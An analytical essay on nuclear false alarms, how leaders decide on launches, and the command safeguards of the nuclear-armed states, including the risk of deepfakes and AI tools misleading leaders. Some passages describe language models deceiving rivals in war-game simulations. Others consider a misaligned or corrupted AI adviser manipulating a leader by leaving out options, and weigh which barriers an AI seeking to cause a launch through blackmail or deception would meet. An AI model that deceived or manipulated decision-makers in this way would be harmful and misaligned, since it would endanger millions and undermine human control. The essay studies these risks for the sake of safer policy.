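On 25 January 1995, Russian radar operators saw a rocket rise from the Norwegian coast. It carried instruments to study the northern lights, but it resembled a missile from an American submarine. The alert reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Officers following the rocket saw within minutes that it was heading away from Russia.

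Norway had told the Russian government about the launch weeks earlier, but the notice never reached the radar crews. Some Russian specialists doubt that anyone around Yeltsin seriously expected war, and a single rocket during a period of fairly good relations was not a very plausible attack, but the alarm still reached a head of state.

In Hawaii on 13 January 2018, a telephone call led to a false alarm. A supervisor at the state's emergency management agency began a surprise drill by ringing staff and posing as the US military's Pacific Command. The recorded message included the word "exercise", but also the sentence "this is not a drill". According to investigators from the Federal Communications Commission, the employee who sent the public alert said they had believed the attack was real. Colleagues who heard the same call understood it was a drill.

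Phones across the state then displayed a warning of an incoming ballistic missile. Officials learned from Pacific Command within minutes that there was no missile, but the agency had not prepared a correction and took 38 minutes to send one. Afterwards it required two people to approve an alert.

The Hawaii alert went to the public and was never close to causing a launch, since the military's own sensors detected no missile. But it is the only one of these cases in which someone imitated a military command, and the imitation unintentionally fooled a trained employee. The colleagues who recognised the drill could have stopped the alert if the agency had already required a second person to approve it.

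### Whether the safeguards did their job

Secretary of Defense Harold Brown told President Carter in June 1980 that another malfunction might well cause another false alert. But Brown also saw "no chance" that anyone would take an irreversible step because of ambiguous computer data, Time reported from the declassified memo. He relied on "human safeguards", the people who read the data and compared it with other sources.

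Huessy, a defence consultant answering critics of America's land-based missiles, takes a similar view in *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report Debunking the Claim*, using a Senate committee's report on the alarms to argue that they did not bring the country close to war. The events offer some support for this. Officers caught each error quickly, and NORAD launched fighters during the November 1979 alarm but not in June 1980, which suggests that it had learned something.

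Scott Sagan, who has explained how redundant backups can fail together, is much less reassured. He treats the alarms as "normal accidents", which complex systems sometimes produce because their parts interact in ways nobody foresaw. A false alarm might have ended differently if it had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. Sagan also argues that officials persuaded themselves the command system was foolproof by blaming a cheap chip or a careless individual when the system's design was at fault.

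Bruce Blair argued that when war planners made launch under attack a standard option in the late 1970s, they weakened an older safeguard, which was to wait for confirmation that an attack was in progress or had already happened. Blair also reported that warning failures continued after 1980 without setting off alerts. This fits Brown's view better than Blair's, because it suggests that officers had become better at containing such failures.

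The absence of a nuclear war cannot settle this dispute. The alarms of November 1979, 3 and 6 June 1980, September 1983 and January 1995 all ended without a launch. If each had the same independent chance of ending in one, those five outcomes would be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a chance as high as 45% per alarm. The real chance was surely far lower, but the evidence for that is the known checks and the several barriers that remained, rather than the outcomes.

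Sagan's point about timing therefore seems the most important. American officers in 1979 and 1980 had no particular reason to expect an attack that day, which made them readier to look for a fault. During a crisis, the political context would make a false alarm more believable. Petrov's case shows that an officer can still recognise an error in tense times, but it helped him that the warning showed a strangely small attack.

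### Fifteen minutes as President

None of the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 required President Carter to decide whether to retaliate. The political scientist Sharon Weiner and the researcher Moritz Kütt used a virtual-reality simulation called The Nuclear Biscuit to study what might happen if an alarm did.

*A VR journey into the nuclear bunker offers chilling lessons* (D'Agostino, 2022) describes a virtual-reality simulation in which participants are sworn in as President before an alarm sounds and an officer hurries them away. They arrive at a secure facility, where a clock is counting down from 15 minutes. Strategic Command tells them to decide before time runs out. If they wait, the incoming strike will destroy the country's land-based missiles.

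Weiner and Kütt ran one experiment and two controlled observations. They collected their data between September and December 2021 from Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security. In *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, an interview with Weiner, Riles reports that two-thirds of participants chose to launch nuclear weapons, often escalating the conflict, even when warned that the alarm might be false.

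An earlier account suggests a higher share. In The Guardian's *15 minutes to save the world* (December 2021), Kütt said that most people had picked an option that escalated the conflict and very few had declined to respond. Data collection ended around then, so the two accounts may cover different groups. Neither Princeton's project description nor Riles's summary gives the number of participants, so it is hard to tell how precise the two-thirds figure is.

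How advisers present the choice may matter as much as the alarm itself. Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* describes a separate survey experiment in which Weiner found that more people declined to launch when the list of options explicitly included not launching. Some of those who switched would otherwise have picked the strike with the fewest casualties. A President can always refuse, but Weiner thinks a frightened person may not remember this, and argues that advisers should present refusal as prominently as the strikes.

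Paul Slovic, Daniel Post and colleagues found a related effect in a survey about a war with Iran. When people could choose between no strike, a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians and one that would kill two million, more of them chose the smaller strike than when it was the only one offered, because the larger strike made it look moderate.

Weiner concluded in a November 2025 lecture that emotion and intuition play a much bigger part in such decisions than deterrence theory assumes, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security (2025). Other researchers can examine the evidence in *Nuclear Biscuit* (Weiner and Kütt, 2025), which includes deposited transcripts of what participants did and of the interviews afterwards.

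We can't tell from the simulation how often a real President would launch. Participants knew that nobody would die, which may have made it easier to strike. Most had presumably never met the commanders who would brief a President, and could not judge whose advice to trust. A third of them may also have held back despite the time pressure. The experiment is more useful as evidence against relying on the President to catch a false alarm that everyone below has missed, because a warning that the data might be wrong did not stop most participants.

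### Calls between capitals

A leader who suspects a false alarm could ask the supposed attacker. Washington and Moscow set up a direct link in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly messages travelled between them. It carries text rather than speech, which gives each side time to translate and choose its words. A 1971 agreement also requires each side to notify the other immediately if its warning systems detect unidentified objects and this could create a risk of nuclear war.

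The 1979 alarm shows how badly such communication can go even without time pressure. Five days after it, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to Carter through his ambassador that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". He was especially worried by press reports that nobody had told America's top leaders about the warning at the time. The Americans replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable", wording that Shulman considered gratuitously insulting. Moscow answered that the reply was not satisfactory.

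Brezhnev had reason to worry, because one side's response to a false alarm can alarm the other. Journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see American forces going on alert and raise their own alert level. An unnamed defence official could not rule it out, and hoped that the Soviet Union had safeguards as good as America's. A quick message explaining the alert could help prevent the other side from responding with its own.

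A denial from the suspected attacker is less helpful to a leader who thinks missiles are already on the way, because a country that had launched a surprise attack would probably deny it, and so would an innocent one. If both are equally likely to deny it, the denial should not change the leader's estimate of whether the attack is real.

Details that the other side can check are worth much more than details it can't. Russian radar crews could have known to expect a research rocket if anyone had passed on Norway's notice. A government that had fired a missile by accident could disclose the missile's launch site and likely target, which a deliberate attacker would want to hide.

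A call between governments also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call with China's defence minister, and China declined.

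## Misleading the leaders who decide

A President who wrongly believes that missiles are on the way can give a genuine order to launch. The codes and crews further down would not stop it, because they guard only against a launch the President has not authorised.

To mislead a leader into ordering a strike, an attacker would have to convince that person of something false, and the officers briefing the leader would have to share the mistake or be unable to correct it in time. The attacker would not need to steal a code or corrupt an officer. They might plant false evidence for the government to find, or work through the AI tools the government uses to interpret evidence and prepare options.

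### Fakes that reach the briefing

Deepfakes could enter the process while officials are checking a warning. In the Foreign Affairs article *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday*, Erin Dumbacher (2025) writes that these officials might consult recent statements by foreign leaders, foreign news reports and social media as well as secret intelligence. Anyone can put a fake into those public sources. Officers, civil servants and political appointees then decide what to pass upwards and how to present it, so a fake could shape the President's briefing even if the President never saw the fake itself.

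A fake could also reach the President directly. Dumbacher points out that President Trump sees deepfakes on his phone and sometimes reposts them, as do many of his close advisers. Policymakers may trust what they see on their own devices more than an intelligence assessment that contradicts it.

Forgers have already imitated the leaders of countries at war. A few weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, a widely shared deepfake showed President Zelensky telling Ukrainians to put down their weapons. In 2023, another led people to believe that President Putin had interrupted state television to declare a full mobilisation. There is no public evidence that either influenced a nuclear decision.

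A fake could be dangerous without showing an attack, by making a leader expect one so that an ordinary false alarm becomes believable. Suppose a warning system always detects a real attack, and on a day without one it has a probability *f* of raising a false alarm. A leader who puts the chance of an attack that day at *p* should, after a warning, put the chance that it is real at *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *f*). If *f* is one in 1,000 and *p* is one in a million, as on a quiet day, the warning has about a 0.1% chance of being real. If fabricated threats and mobilisation orders have raised the leader's estimate of *p* to one in 100, the same warning appears to have a 91% chance of being real.

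The numbers are invented, but they show how an attacker could make a warning system much more dangerous without tampering with it. Dumbacher describes a similar danger, in which a leader who has watched a deepfake mistakes Russian missile tests for the start of an offensive, or Chinese live-fire exercises for an attack on American allies. The attacker would still need a real event to happen at the right moment. On most days that would be a matter of luck, but less so in a crisis, when forces on both sides are moving.

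Outsiders can most easily fake evidence of what an enemy intends, such as a speech, an order to mobilise or a leaked conversation. Such evidence leaves officers time to question an order to strike. Evidence of missiles in flight would leave them very little time, but a forged video cannot make satellites and radars detect a launch.

### Lin's three scenarios

Herbert Lin's *AI in the information ecosystem and its impact on nuclear escalation*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in March 2026, describes how fakes could feed a crisis that has already begun. Its three hypothetical cases concern Taiwan, a confrontation between the United States and North Korea, and a NATO exercise that triggers a crisis in Europe (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026). In *Introduction*, Drollette (2026) calls AI a "threat multiplier" in these scenarios, one that shapes what each side perceives,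 contaminates intelligence and confuses the signals nuclear-armed states use to show one another their intentions.

In this argument, the number of fakes matters as much as their realism. In a passage reprinted by Genetic Literacy Project's *Viewpoint* (2026), Lin warns of a flood of "plausible but false leads that analysts must treat as potentially meaningful". Even an agency that rejects every fake spends time on each one, and it may have little time to spare in a crisis. Lin also expects more groups to be able to do this, because language models take far less expertise to use than older methods of producing false content. The fakes could therefore come from someone other than the two governments in a dispute, and a third party that wanted them to fight could lead each to blame the other.

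Drollette cites a real episode as evidence that such scenarios are less far-fetched than they look. In October 2022, Russia claimed that Ukraine was about to set off a "dirty bomb", a device that spreads radioactive material. Polina Sinovets argues that Putin used deepfakes and other disinformation to promote the claim and justify in advance a possible Russian use of a tactical nuclear weapon. Russia did not use one. If Sinovets is right, a nuclear-armed leader used fakes as a pretext, which is a different danger from a leader believing them. Still, the episode shows that false evidence about nuclear weapons has already played a part in a war involving a nuclear power.

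In late 2025, the company Reality Defender, working with two NATO bodies, tested whether fakes could influence trained military staff. Experienced operational planners were given a fictional conflict with a mix of accurate reports and fabricated material. According to Biometric Update's *With NATO experiment, Reality Defender exposes military's deepfake weakness*, participants repeatedly ignored accurate reporting in favour of one fake news video, and planners ordered military action because of it.

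The result deserves some caution because Reality Defender sells deepfake detection and ordering an attack on an imaginary region has no real consequences. The planners were also choosing conventional action, well below a nuclear strike. Even so, having many sources helps only if people give more weight to the reliable ones, and the planners did not use the correct information they had.

### AI inside warning and planning

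An AI tool that combines sensor data could affect the evidence of missiles in flight, which is hard for an outside forger to reach. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) summarises a workshop of 30 specialists, some of them from the government. It describes the United States as already using "classic AI", software that follows programmed rules, to combine data from several command centres for early warning. The military was probably exploring machine learning, in which software finds patterns in data, but it was unclear whether it was considering generative AI, the kind behind chatbots.

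The participants thought much of NC3 was too old to run modern AI soon. They knew of no agreed US guidance for judging where AI should be used, or for comparing it with other ways of giving leaders more time. Some worried that AI would instead give them less time, because quick analysis encourages quick decisions.

The Pentagon has since become more ambitious. In December 2025 it launched GenAI.mil, a platform of AI tools for its employees. In September 2026 its Defense Innovation Unit sought software to combine live video, satellite images, radar data and classified reports into alerts about space and missile threats, according to Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026). The software should deliver results within five seconds of receiving the data, and preferably within two. Each alert would carry a confidence score and could go to an analyst or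 straight into an automated process.

A confidence score could be especially misleading in a nuclear warning. Weather forecasters can check whether it rained on 70% of the days when they forecast a 70% chance. Nobody can run that check on warnings of nuclear attack, because nobody has attacked with nuclear weapons since 1945. Dumbacher expects developers would have to train such a system on missile tests, space tracking and synthetic data. The system could become very good at recognising a missile, but its estimate that a nuclear war had started would still be untested.

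In the stage before an enemy launch, known as "left of launch", the military tries to predict the launch and stop it. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* reports that AI is increasingly part of the systems that make these predictions. A mistaken prediction could prompt an attack on another country's missiles while they were still on the ground, and radar could not disprove the prediction because nothing would be in the air yet.

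In *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Lin (2025) suggests that a use of AI is less risky if people have time to review the output, can check it against facts, and can switch the AI off without disabling everything else. Scheduling maintenance meets all three conditions, while advising on whether to launch meets none. Monitoring for attacks falls in between. Lin doubts that AI would make anyone much surer of an adversary's intentions.

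AI also could not have solved the problem of November 1979, when simulated missiles appeared on live screens. Lin argues that recognising the data as a test required knowledge from outside the command system. A program given only the false data would have had no more reason to doubt it than the officers did, and might have reported an attack with high confidence.

### Trusting the machine

Officers can override a faulty tool, but people often don't because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over contrary evidence. In an experiment published in 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave volunteers a simulated flying task that involved monitoring gauges and responding to events. Some had a computer aid that was usually right but occasionally wrong. Those with the aid did worse than those without it. They missed events that the aid failed to point out,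 and sometimes followed its bad advice even though other gauges, which were always accurate, contradicted it.

The experiment resembles a warning centre in that the correct information was available, yet people failed to use it. But its volunteers, unlike warning officers, had not spent years watching for missiles, and training may make a difference. Dumbacher cites research in which people with average familiarity with AI tended to defer to it, even on matters of national security, and argues that advisers without extensive training might assume AI-generated content was accurate. The officers who dealt with the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 checked the sensors instead of deferring to their computers.

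Frequent false alarms gave those officers regular practice at doubting their equipment, and better software might weaken that habit. If AI filters out nearly all such alarms, the people who receive the rest will rarely have seen the system fail. The workshop participants were also concerned that people who rely on machines lose the skills they would need when the machines go wrong. A military that adopts such tools could counter this with drills in which the software gives wrong answers with high stated confidence.

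Agahi argues that accepting AI-generated assessments without verifying the underlying intelligence has already proved dangerous in conventional war. Agahi cites a strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, which killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The American military was using AI in that war to analyse intelligence and identify potential targets, which made targeting much faster.

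An AI tool could also mislead on purpose. An attacker might corrupt its data or instructions, or the tool might be misaligned and pursue an aim of its own. Either way, it would have an advantage over a stranger, because the leader's staff would have asked for its advice. It might not need to state anything false. It could leave not launching off its list of options, an omission that made people in Weiner's survey more likely to strike. The studies of AI persuasion also suggest that its influence is strongest soon after a conversation, which is when a leader in a nuclear crisis would be deciding.

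### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers can't easily test what advice a model would give in a nuclear crisis, but they have studied how models behave when they play the leaders. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports the King's College London study behind the headlines about chatbots and nuclear war. Payne had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself.

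On each turn, a model assessed the crisis, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time, with options ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. This table gives the share of games in which each model reached each level of escalation.

| Model | Nuclear signals, such as alerts | Use of tactical nuclear weapons | Threat of strategic nuclear strikes | All-out nuclear war |
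|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

*Shall we play a game?* (2026), Payne's own summary, reports that almost all the games involved tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for battlefield use. All-out nuclear war happened only three times, and a model chose it only once, when Gemini did so within four turns. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose something less extreme, but a random accident built into the simulation raised it to the maximum. The paper also gives 95% as the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, so the figure in the headlines is not a rate of all-out war.

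The accidents were meant to imitate the confusion of war, and 86% of the games had at least one. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a LessWrong critique, objects that the accidents could only make an action more aggressive, and only after a game had reached the nuclear levels. This is a fair criticism of the overall amount of escalation, but it does not explain why, in more than 300 turns, the models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

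GPT-5.2's response to deadlines is probably the most relevant result. It used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time in games without a deadline and every time in games with one. Payne acknowledges that the deadline games also had different storylines, so the deadline may not fully explain the difference. But a model that gives cautious advice in an unhurried test might give very different advice with missiles supposedly minutes away, and officials who had tested it only in calm conditions would not know this.

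The models also deceived one another. At low stakes Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time, but once the conflict escalated it usually went further than it had announced. Deceiving rivals is part of strategy in a game like this, so the result is weak evidence that a model would deceive the leader it was working for. It does show that these models could build a reputation for honesty and then exploit it.

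In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models a role closer to that of an adviser. The models recommended a course of action in 151 scenarios written by specialists in international relations, with real countries as the decision-makers. The models answered every version of every question five times, giving about 380,000 responses.

In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the share of responses recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these were threats. Each model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of its responses, and Claude never did. These models look far more restrained than Payne's, although some came from the same developers. But the tasks were very different, because these models answered single multiple-choice questions while Payne's played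 a long contest against a rival who was also escalating. Neither study's rates can be applied to a real crisis.

Small changes in wording affected some of the advice. When the researchers added sentences describing a threat to the country's survival and raising a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response, DeepSeek's rate of nuclear recommendations rose by 8.3 percentage points, GPT's by 4.2 and GLM's by 4.1. The other five models showed no significant change. Someone who could influence the wording of a question might therefore influence some models' answers, though not by very much.

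The answers also varied between runs. All five runs gave the same answer on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked twice might notice the inconsistency and stop trusting the tool, but one who already favoured a strike could keep asking until the tool recommended one.

Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, and they do not support using language models to make nuclear decisions. Neither study tested whether the advice changed a human leader's decision. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) think that current systems could amplify leaders' blind spots and overload them with information in a crisis. Adding an AI adviser to Weiner and Kütt's virtual bunker could test this directly.

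### Reasons to doubt the threat

A leader is much harder to fool than a member of the public watching a video online. The President has secure communications and an intelligence service, and in a warning conference would hear from officers whose job is to say how confident they are in the warning. An outside attacker would have to deceive these officers and the intelligence service too, or deceive the President without alerting them. Many of them would already suspect a fake, because officials now discuss the danger openly. A US special operations leader did so in August 2026 (Tucker, 2026, *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*).

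Leaders who doubted every message would be harder to trick into a war, but also harder to talk out of one, because they would doubt true messages too. If a country fired a missile by accident and its president appeared on video to explain, the other side might dismiss the video as a deepfake.

Some analysts think the debate gives machines too large a role. AI Frontiers argues that the use of nuclear weapons will always depend on political and military decisions. It adds that nobody has data from nuclear wars to train a system to fight one. Dumbacher wants AI kept out of early warning because of the same lack of data. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* rejects both hype and fear, and predicts that AI's most important effect will be on how people think about escalation, risk and bargaining.

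These arguments are strong against a machine that launches on its own, but much weaker against a misled leader, because the leader's mistake would also be a human decision. If AI's influence works mainly by shaping what people believe and which options they consider, a deceiver would do best to target a leader's beliefs.

How far leaders would rely on AI is uncertain. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* says they are highly likely to make increasing use of it for support in nuclear decisions. At the Federation of American Scientists' workshop, some participants thought that national leaders might be slower to trust AI because they tend to be older. Others replied that leaders are often keener on AI than their subordinates.

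### What human control leaves open

Governments have mostly responded to AI by promising to keep people in charge. In November 2024, President Biden and China's President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have made such a commitment, all but Israel and North Korea. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* welcomes the nonbinding agreement between Washington and Beijing, but warns that it overshadows the risk of AI giving leaders false confidence in their information. A president who ordered a strike because of a deepfake would still be keeping the commitment, because a human would have made the decision.

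American policy goes a little further. The 2022 commitment covers every action critical to "informing and executing" the President's decision, so a person must take part in preparing the information as well as in giving the order. Lin doubts this is enough, and asks what would happen if a President were "being informed only by screens driven by GPT". People would take part at every stage but could all be repeating the same machine's error. The law Congress passed for 2025 has a similar limit. It protects the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out a decision, but a deceived President and an obedient crew would still be taking those actions.

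Fail-safe reviews, like Kirkpatrick's in 1992 and the one that Congress ordered in 2022, could do more, because they look for weaknesses in the system as it works in practice. A review that traced each piece of warning data from the sensor to the President could show where one program had become the only source for several apparently separate reports. But the latest review ended in 2024, before the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil or sought its new alert software. Congress would have to order reviews regularly to cover new tools.

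Another common proposal is to add people to the decision. Dumbacher suggests that policymakers might require future presidents to confer with congressional leaders before a nuclear first strike. This could expose a fake if those leaders had their own information or more time. But a President who believed that enemy missiles were on the way would regard the strike as retaliation, so the rule would seem not to apply. Consultation would also help little if everyone consulted had seen the same false evidence.

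Dumbacher's alternative is to require a period for intelligence professionals to validate the information behind a decision. This directly addresses the problem of a misled leader, since it allows time to discover that the information is false. Like Winnefeld, Dumbacher thinks the United States could tolerate a delay in its response. If the attack is real, the country might lose its land-based missiles and perhaps its President while it waits, but if the attack is not real, the delay would prevent a war.

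Other measures would make the information more trustworthy. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images, already adds a notice to reports that contain machine-generated content. Dumbacher wants other agencies to label such content in a common way, and wants people on critical national security calls to consider only verified and unaltered data. Wilde (2025), in *Pyrite or Panic?*, also favours institutional defences against deepfakes over digital ones. Labels would show a President's advisers which parts of their own briefing came from a machine and needed a second look, but they would not stop forgers, who would leave them off.

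## How the barriers differ between nuclear-armed states

An American launch crew needs a code from outside before it can launch its missiles, but a British submarine crew does not. Each nuclear-armed state has struck its own balance between ensuring that its weapons can always be launched when ordered and ensuring that they are never launched without authorization. An AI system trying to cause a launch through blackmail or deception would therefore face different obstacles in each state.

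Outsiders know much less about the other eight states than about the United States. *The Finger on the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019) compares all nine, and its authors found that researchers had published almost nothing similar since 1975. Some of their evidence comes from unnamed officials or from books written in the 1990s. Estimates of where states keep their warheads are more recent. Kristensen and Korda update theirs every year in *World nuclear forces* (2026), but warn that governments are becoming more secretive. The last treaty that produced official American and Russian figures expired in February 2026.

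| State | Who authorises | Enabling code held outside the unit | People who must act | Authority passed down in advance | Warheads kept apart from missiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | President, probably with two others | Yes | At least two officers | Yes, under strict conditions | Not on long-range missiles |
| United Kingdom | Prime Minister | No | Several officers on board | Yes, by sealed letter | No |
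| France | President | Yes | At least two | Secret | Not on submarines |
| China | Central Military Commission | Reported in 2008 | At least two at several steps | None known | Nearly all |
| India | Prime Minister | Unknown | Probably two or more | Back-up chain exists, details secret | Mostly |
| Pakistan | A committee of ministers and officers | Yes | Two, or three at some points | The law allows it | Reportedly, in peacetime |
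| Israel | Prime Minister, probably with the defence minister | Unknown | Probably two | Unknown | Unknown |
| North Korea | Kim Jong Un | Unknown | Unknown | Yes, under a 2022 law | Unknown |

### Russia and the Perimeter system

Russia's 2014 military doctrine leaves the decision to use nuclear weapons to the president, who probably could not carry it out alone. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes the procedure Russia inherited from the Soviet Union. After a warning of attack, an officer at the General Staff, which directs the armed forces, would set up a call between the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they agreed, they would send the preliminary command, without which no launch order can physically reach the forces.

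Russia's president, defense minister and chief of the General Staff each have a briefcase terminal, and permission to use nuclear weapons requires codes from at least two of them (Ryabikhin, *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*, 2019). Lewis and Tertrais are less sure whether the chief of the General Staff has a briefcase and exactly what role each person plays. They report that the General Staff holds the launch codes and would send the order itself.

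On this evidence, a blackmailed Russian crew would be no more able to launch than an American one. A deepfake that fooled the president would also have to fool at least one other official. Podvig learned in a 2002 interview that Soviet designers wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. No public evidence shows whether they achieved this.

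Podvig relies heavily on a 2003 book by Valery Yarynich, as do Lewis and Tertrais, so their agreement partly reflects a shared source. Podvig also says that today's procedure may differ from the Soviet one.

If three people had to approve every launch, an enemy might hope to prevent retaliation by killing them. Perimeter, a back-up system from the 1980s, is meant to make retaliation possible even then. It uses missiles that carry radio transmitters instead of warheads and broadcast the launch order directly to the silos. Once the leaders have sent the preliminary command, officers at a reserve command post can issue the order themselves, but only if they have confirmation of nuclear explosions and have lost contact with both the leaders and the General Staff.

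Russia's Perimeter system, better known as the "Dead Hand", is probably less automatic than many accounts suggest. RAND calls it automated and lists a false indication of attack by the system as one of three routes to accidental nuclear war. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*, the power to launch passes to whoever is on duty, perhaps a 25-year-old junior officer. Podvig cites Soviet documents showing that officials considered a fully automatic mode in the 1980s, but that the idea lacked support and the system never ran that way. Someone would still have to assess the situation, though nobody outside Russia knows how much freedom that person would have.

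Podvig's version deserves more weight because it is based on documents. The commander of Russia's missile forces confirmed in 2011 that Perimeter was still on duty, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) reports a recent upgrade to the transmitter missiles. However, the public description of Perimeter's rules is about 40 years old.

An outsider could not create Perimeter's conditions with a forged video. The system seems most dangerous in a real nuclear war, when a few officers might have to decide whether millions of people live or die while knowing almost nothing about what had happened above ground.

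The Soviet plan to wait for nuclear explosions was another protection against deception, and it would probably have kept Petrov's false alarm from leading to a strike. Since 2020, Russian policy has also listed reliable data on a ballistic missile attack as grounds for using nuclear weapons, and in 2024 the government added a massive launch of aircraft and other weapons. Podvig suspects that the wording is partly meant to keep enemies uncertain and that the basic procedure has not changed. If he is wrong, Russia has given up one of the best defences any state had against a false alarm.

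### Britain's sealed letters

All British nuclear weapons are on submarines, and only the Prime Minister can authorise their use. A defence minister repeated this in the House of Commons in February 2026 (Hansard, *Nuclear Deterrent*, 2026). SIPRI, a Swedish research institute, has described a rule requiring both the Prime Minister and a senior deputy to transmit the order. Former officials who spoke to Lewis and Tertrais firmly reject a similar claim about the head of the armed forces.

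In Britain, two people handle a launch order at every stage, and two officers other than the captain authenticate it on board the submarine. The most authoritative public account is *United Kingdom* (Gower, 2019), written by a retired rear admiral who worked on the command system until 2014. He used only information the government had already disclosed, most of it since 2008.

British submarines do not have the coded locks that American ones received in the 1990s. Gower attributes this to the "letters of last resort", in which each new Prime Minister tells the submarine captains what to do if an attack has destroyed the government and its means of sending orders. A captain who needed a code from London could not then carry out an order to fire, so each submarine sails with everything it needs to launch.

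According to Lewis and Tertrais, previous British Prime Ministers could use their letters to nuclear submarine captains to order retaliation, forbid it, leave the choice to the captain or place the submarine under an ally's command. Only the Prime Minister who wrote the letters knows what they say. After Andy Burnham became Prime Minister in 2026, the Ministry of Defence said in reply to a freedom of information request that it had no record even of the options (Pashby, in *Command options for PMs' apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains*).

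The main safeguard against a British crew launching without an order is therefore the number of people who would have to agree.

Persuading them that Britain had been destroyed would still be very hard. Gower says the captain must complete a long, exhaustive series of checks before opening the letter, which might forbid retaliation. In peacetime the missiles have no targets loaded and are at several days' notice to fire, which leaves plenty of time to correct a mistaken belief.

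### China's stored warheads

China has relied mainly on keeping warheads away from missiles. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that China has about 620 warheads and stores nearly all of them apart from the missiles. A missile crew willing to fire without an order would usually have no nuclear warhead on its missile, and would need help from the separate units that store, transport and mount the warheads.

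China's Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs, commands the country's nuclear forces. In April 2026 the Chinese government described this command as "highly centralized". Lewis and Tertrais think the decision would probably be Xi's alone, since the commission's other members in 2019 were all military officers. They cite one researcher's claim that missiles and warheads each need a separate order from the top. They also cite a 2008 book that describes special codes and a launch process that aborts if anyone breaks the verification rules. These details come from only a few scholars.

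There are signs that China is starting to keep some warheads on missiles. Kristensen and Korda put the number at up to 34 in January 2026. The Pentagon reported in 2025 that China had loaded more than 100 missiles into new silos, but Kristensen and colleagues found no widespread loading in commercial satellite images. American officials have told them privately that Chinese submarines carry warheads on patrol, but nobody has confirmed this. They also think Xi, who has purged many senior officers, is unlikely to trust the military with warheads in normal times.

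China's plans for responding to a warning of attack are also unclear. The Pentagon says China is working towards being able to launch its missiles before enemy warheads land. *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* (Liang, 2026) reports that a Chinese policy paper from November 2025 mentions better early warning and "rapid response" but does not confirm the Pentagon's claim.

Kristensen and colleagues are more confident about China than about India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea. But they warn that governments and researchers often build on each other's estimates, so a single guess can seem to be confirmed by several sources.

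Storing warheads separately is a strong barrier in peacetime, even if an entire crew has been deceived. It is much weaker in a crisis, because the commission would raise the alert level and troops would begin mounting warheads.

### Pakistan and India

The Prime Minister chairs Pakistan's nine-member National Command Authority, which consists of five ministers and four senior officers. A retired general who ran the nuclear programme said in 2008 that members would seek consensus but could decide by majority vote. Lewis and Tertrais infer that the military would decide in practice because it has a majority on the committee that controls nuclear use. But by their own count, officers hold at most half the seats, though the army's political influence may matter more than its share of the seats.

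Pakistani officials have described enabling codes, a two-person rule and, at some points, a three-person rule. One former official said the enabling code is divided among three people. These claims come from people with an interest in reassuring the world, and most date from 2004 to 2013.

A 2010 law lets the Prime Minister, after consulting the authority, delegate its powers to two senior military officials, who may pass them on to "any employee". No public evidence shows that a Prime Minister has delegated powers over nuclear use, and planners said in the early 2000s that they did not intend to.

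Short-range nuclear missiles, which Pakistan developed to stop an Indian armoured advance, could strain that policy. They would have to be near the fighting to be useful, and Indian troops might overrun them there or cut their communications. A government that feared losing them might mount the warheads early and give local commanders more freedom. In May 2025, India struck Pakistani air and missile bases that, according to Kristensen and Korda, analysts believe have nuclear roles. Both governments took care to keep the conflict conventional, but it showed how quickly such pressure could arise.

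In India, a political council considers nuclear use, but under the military's 2017 doctrine the Prime Minister alone makes the final decision. The national security adviser may have to authenticate the order. Civilian agencies used to keep the warheads until leaders ordered their use, but the 2017 doctrine puts all of them under a military command. Kristensen and Korda think India may now put a few warheads on one submarine for occasional patrols.

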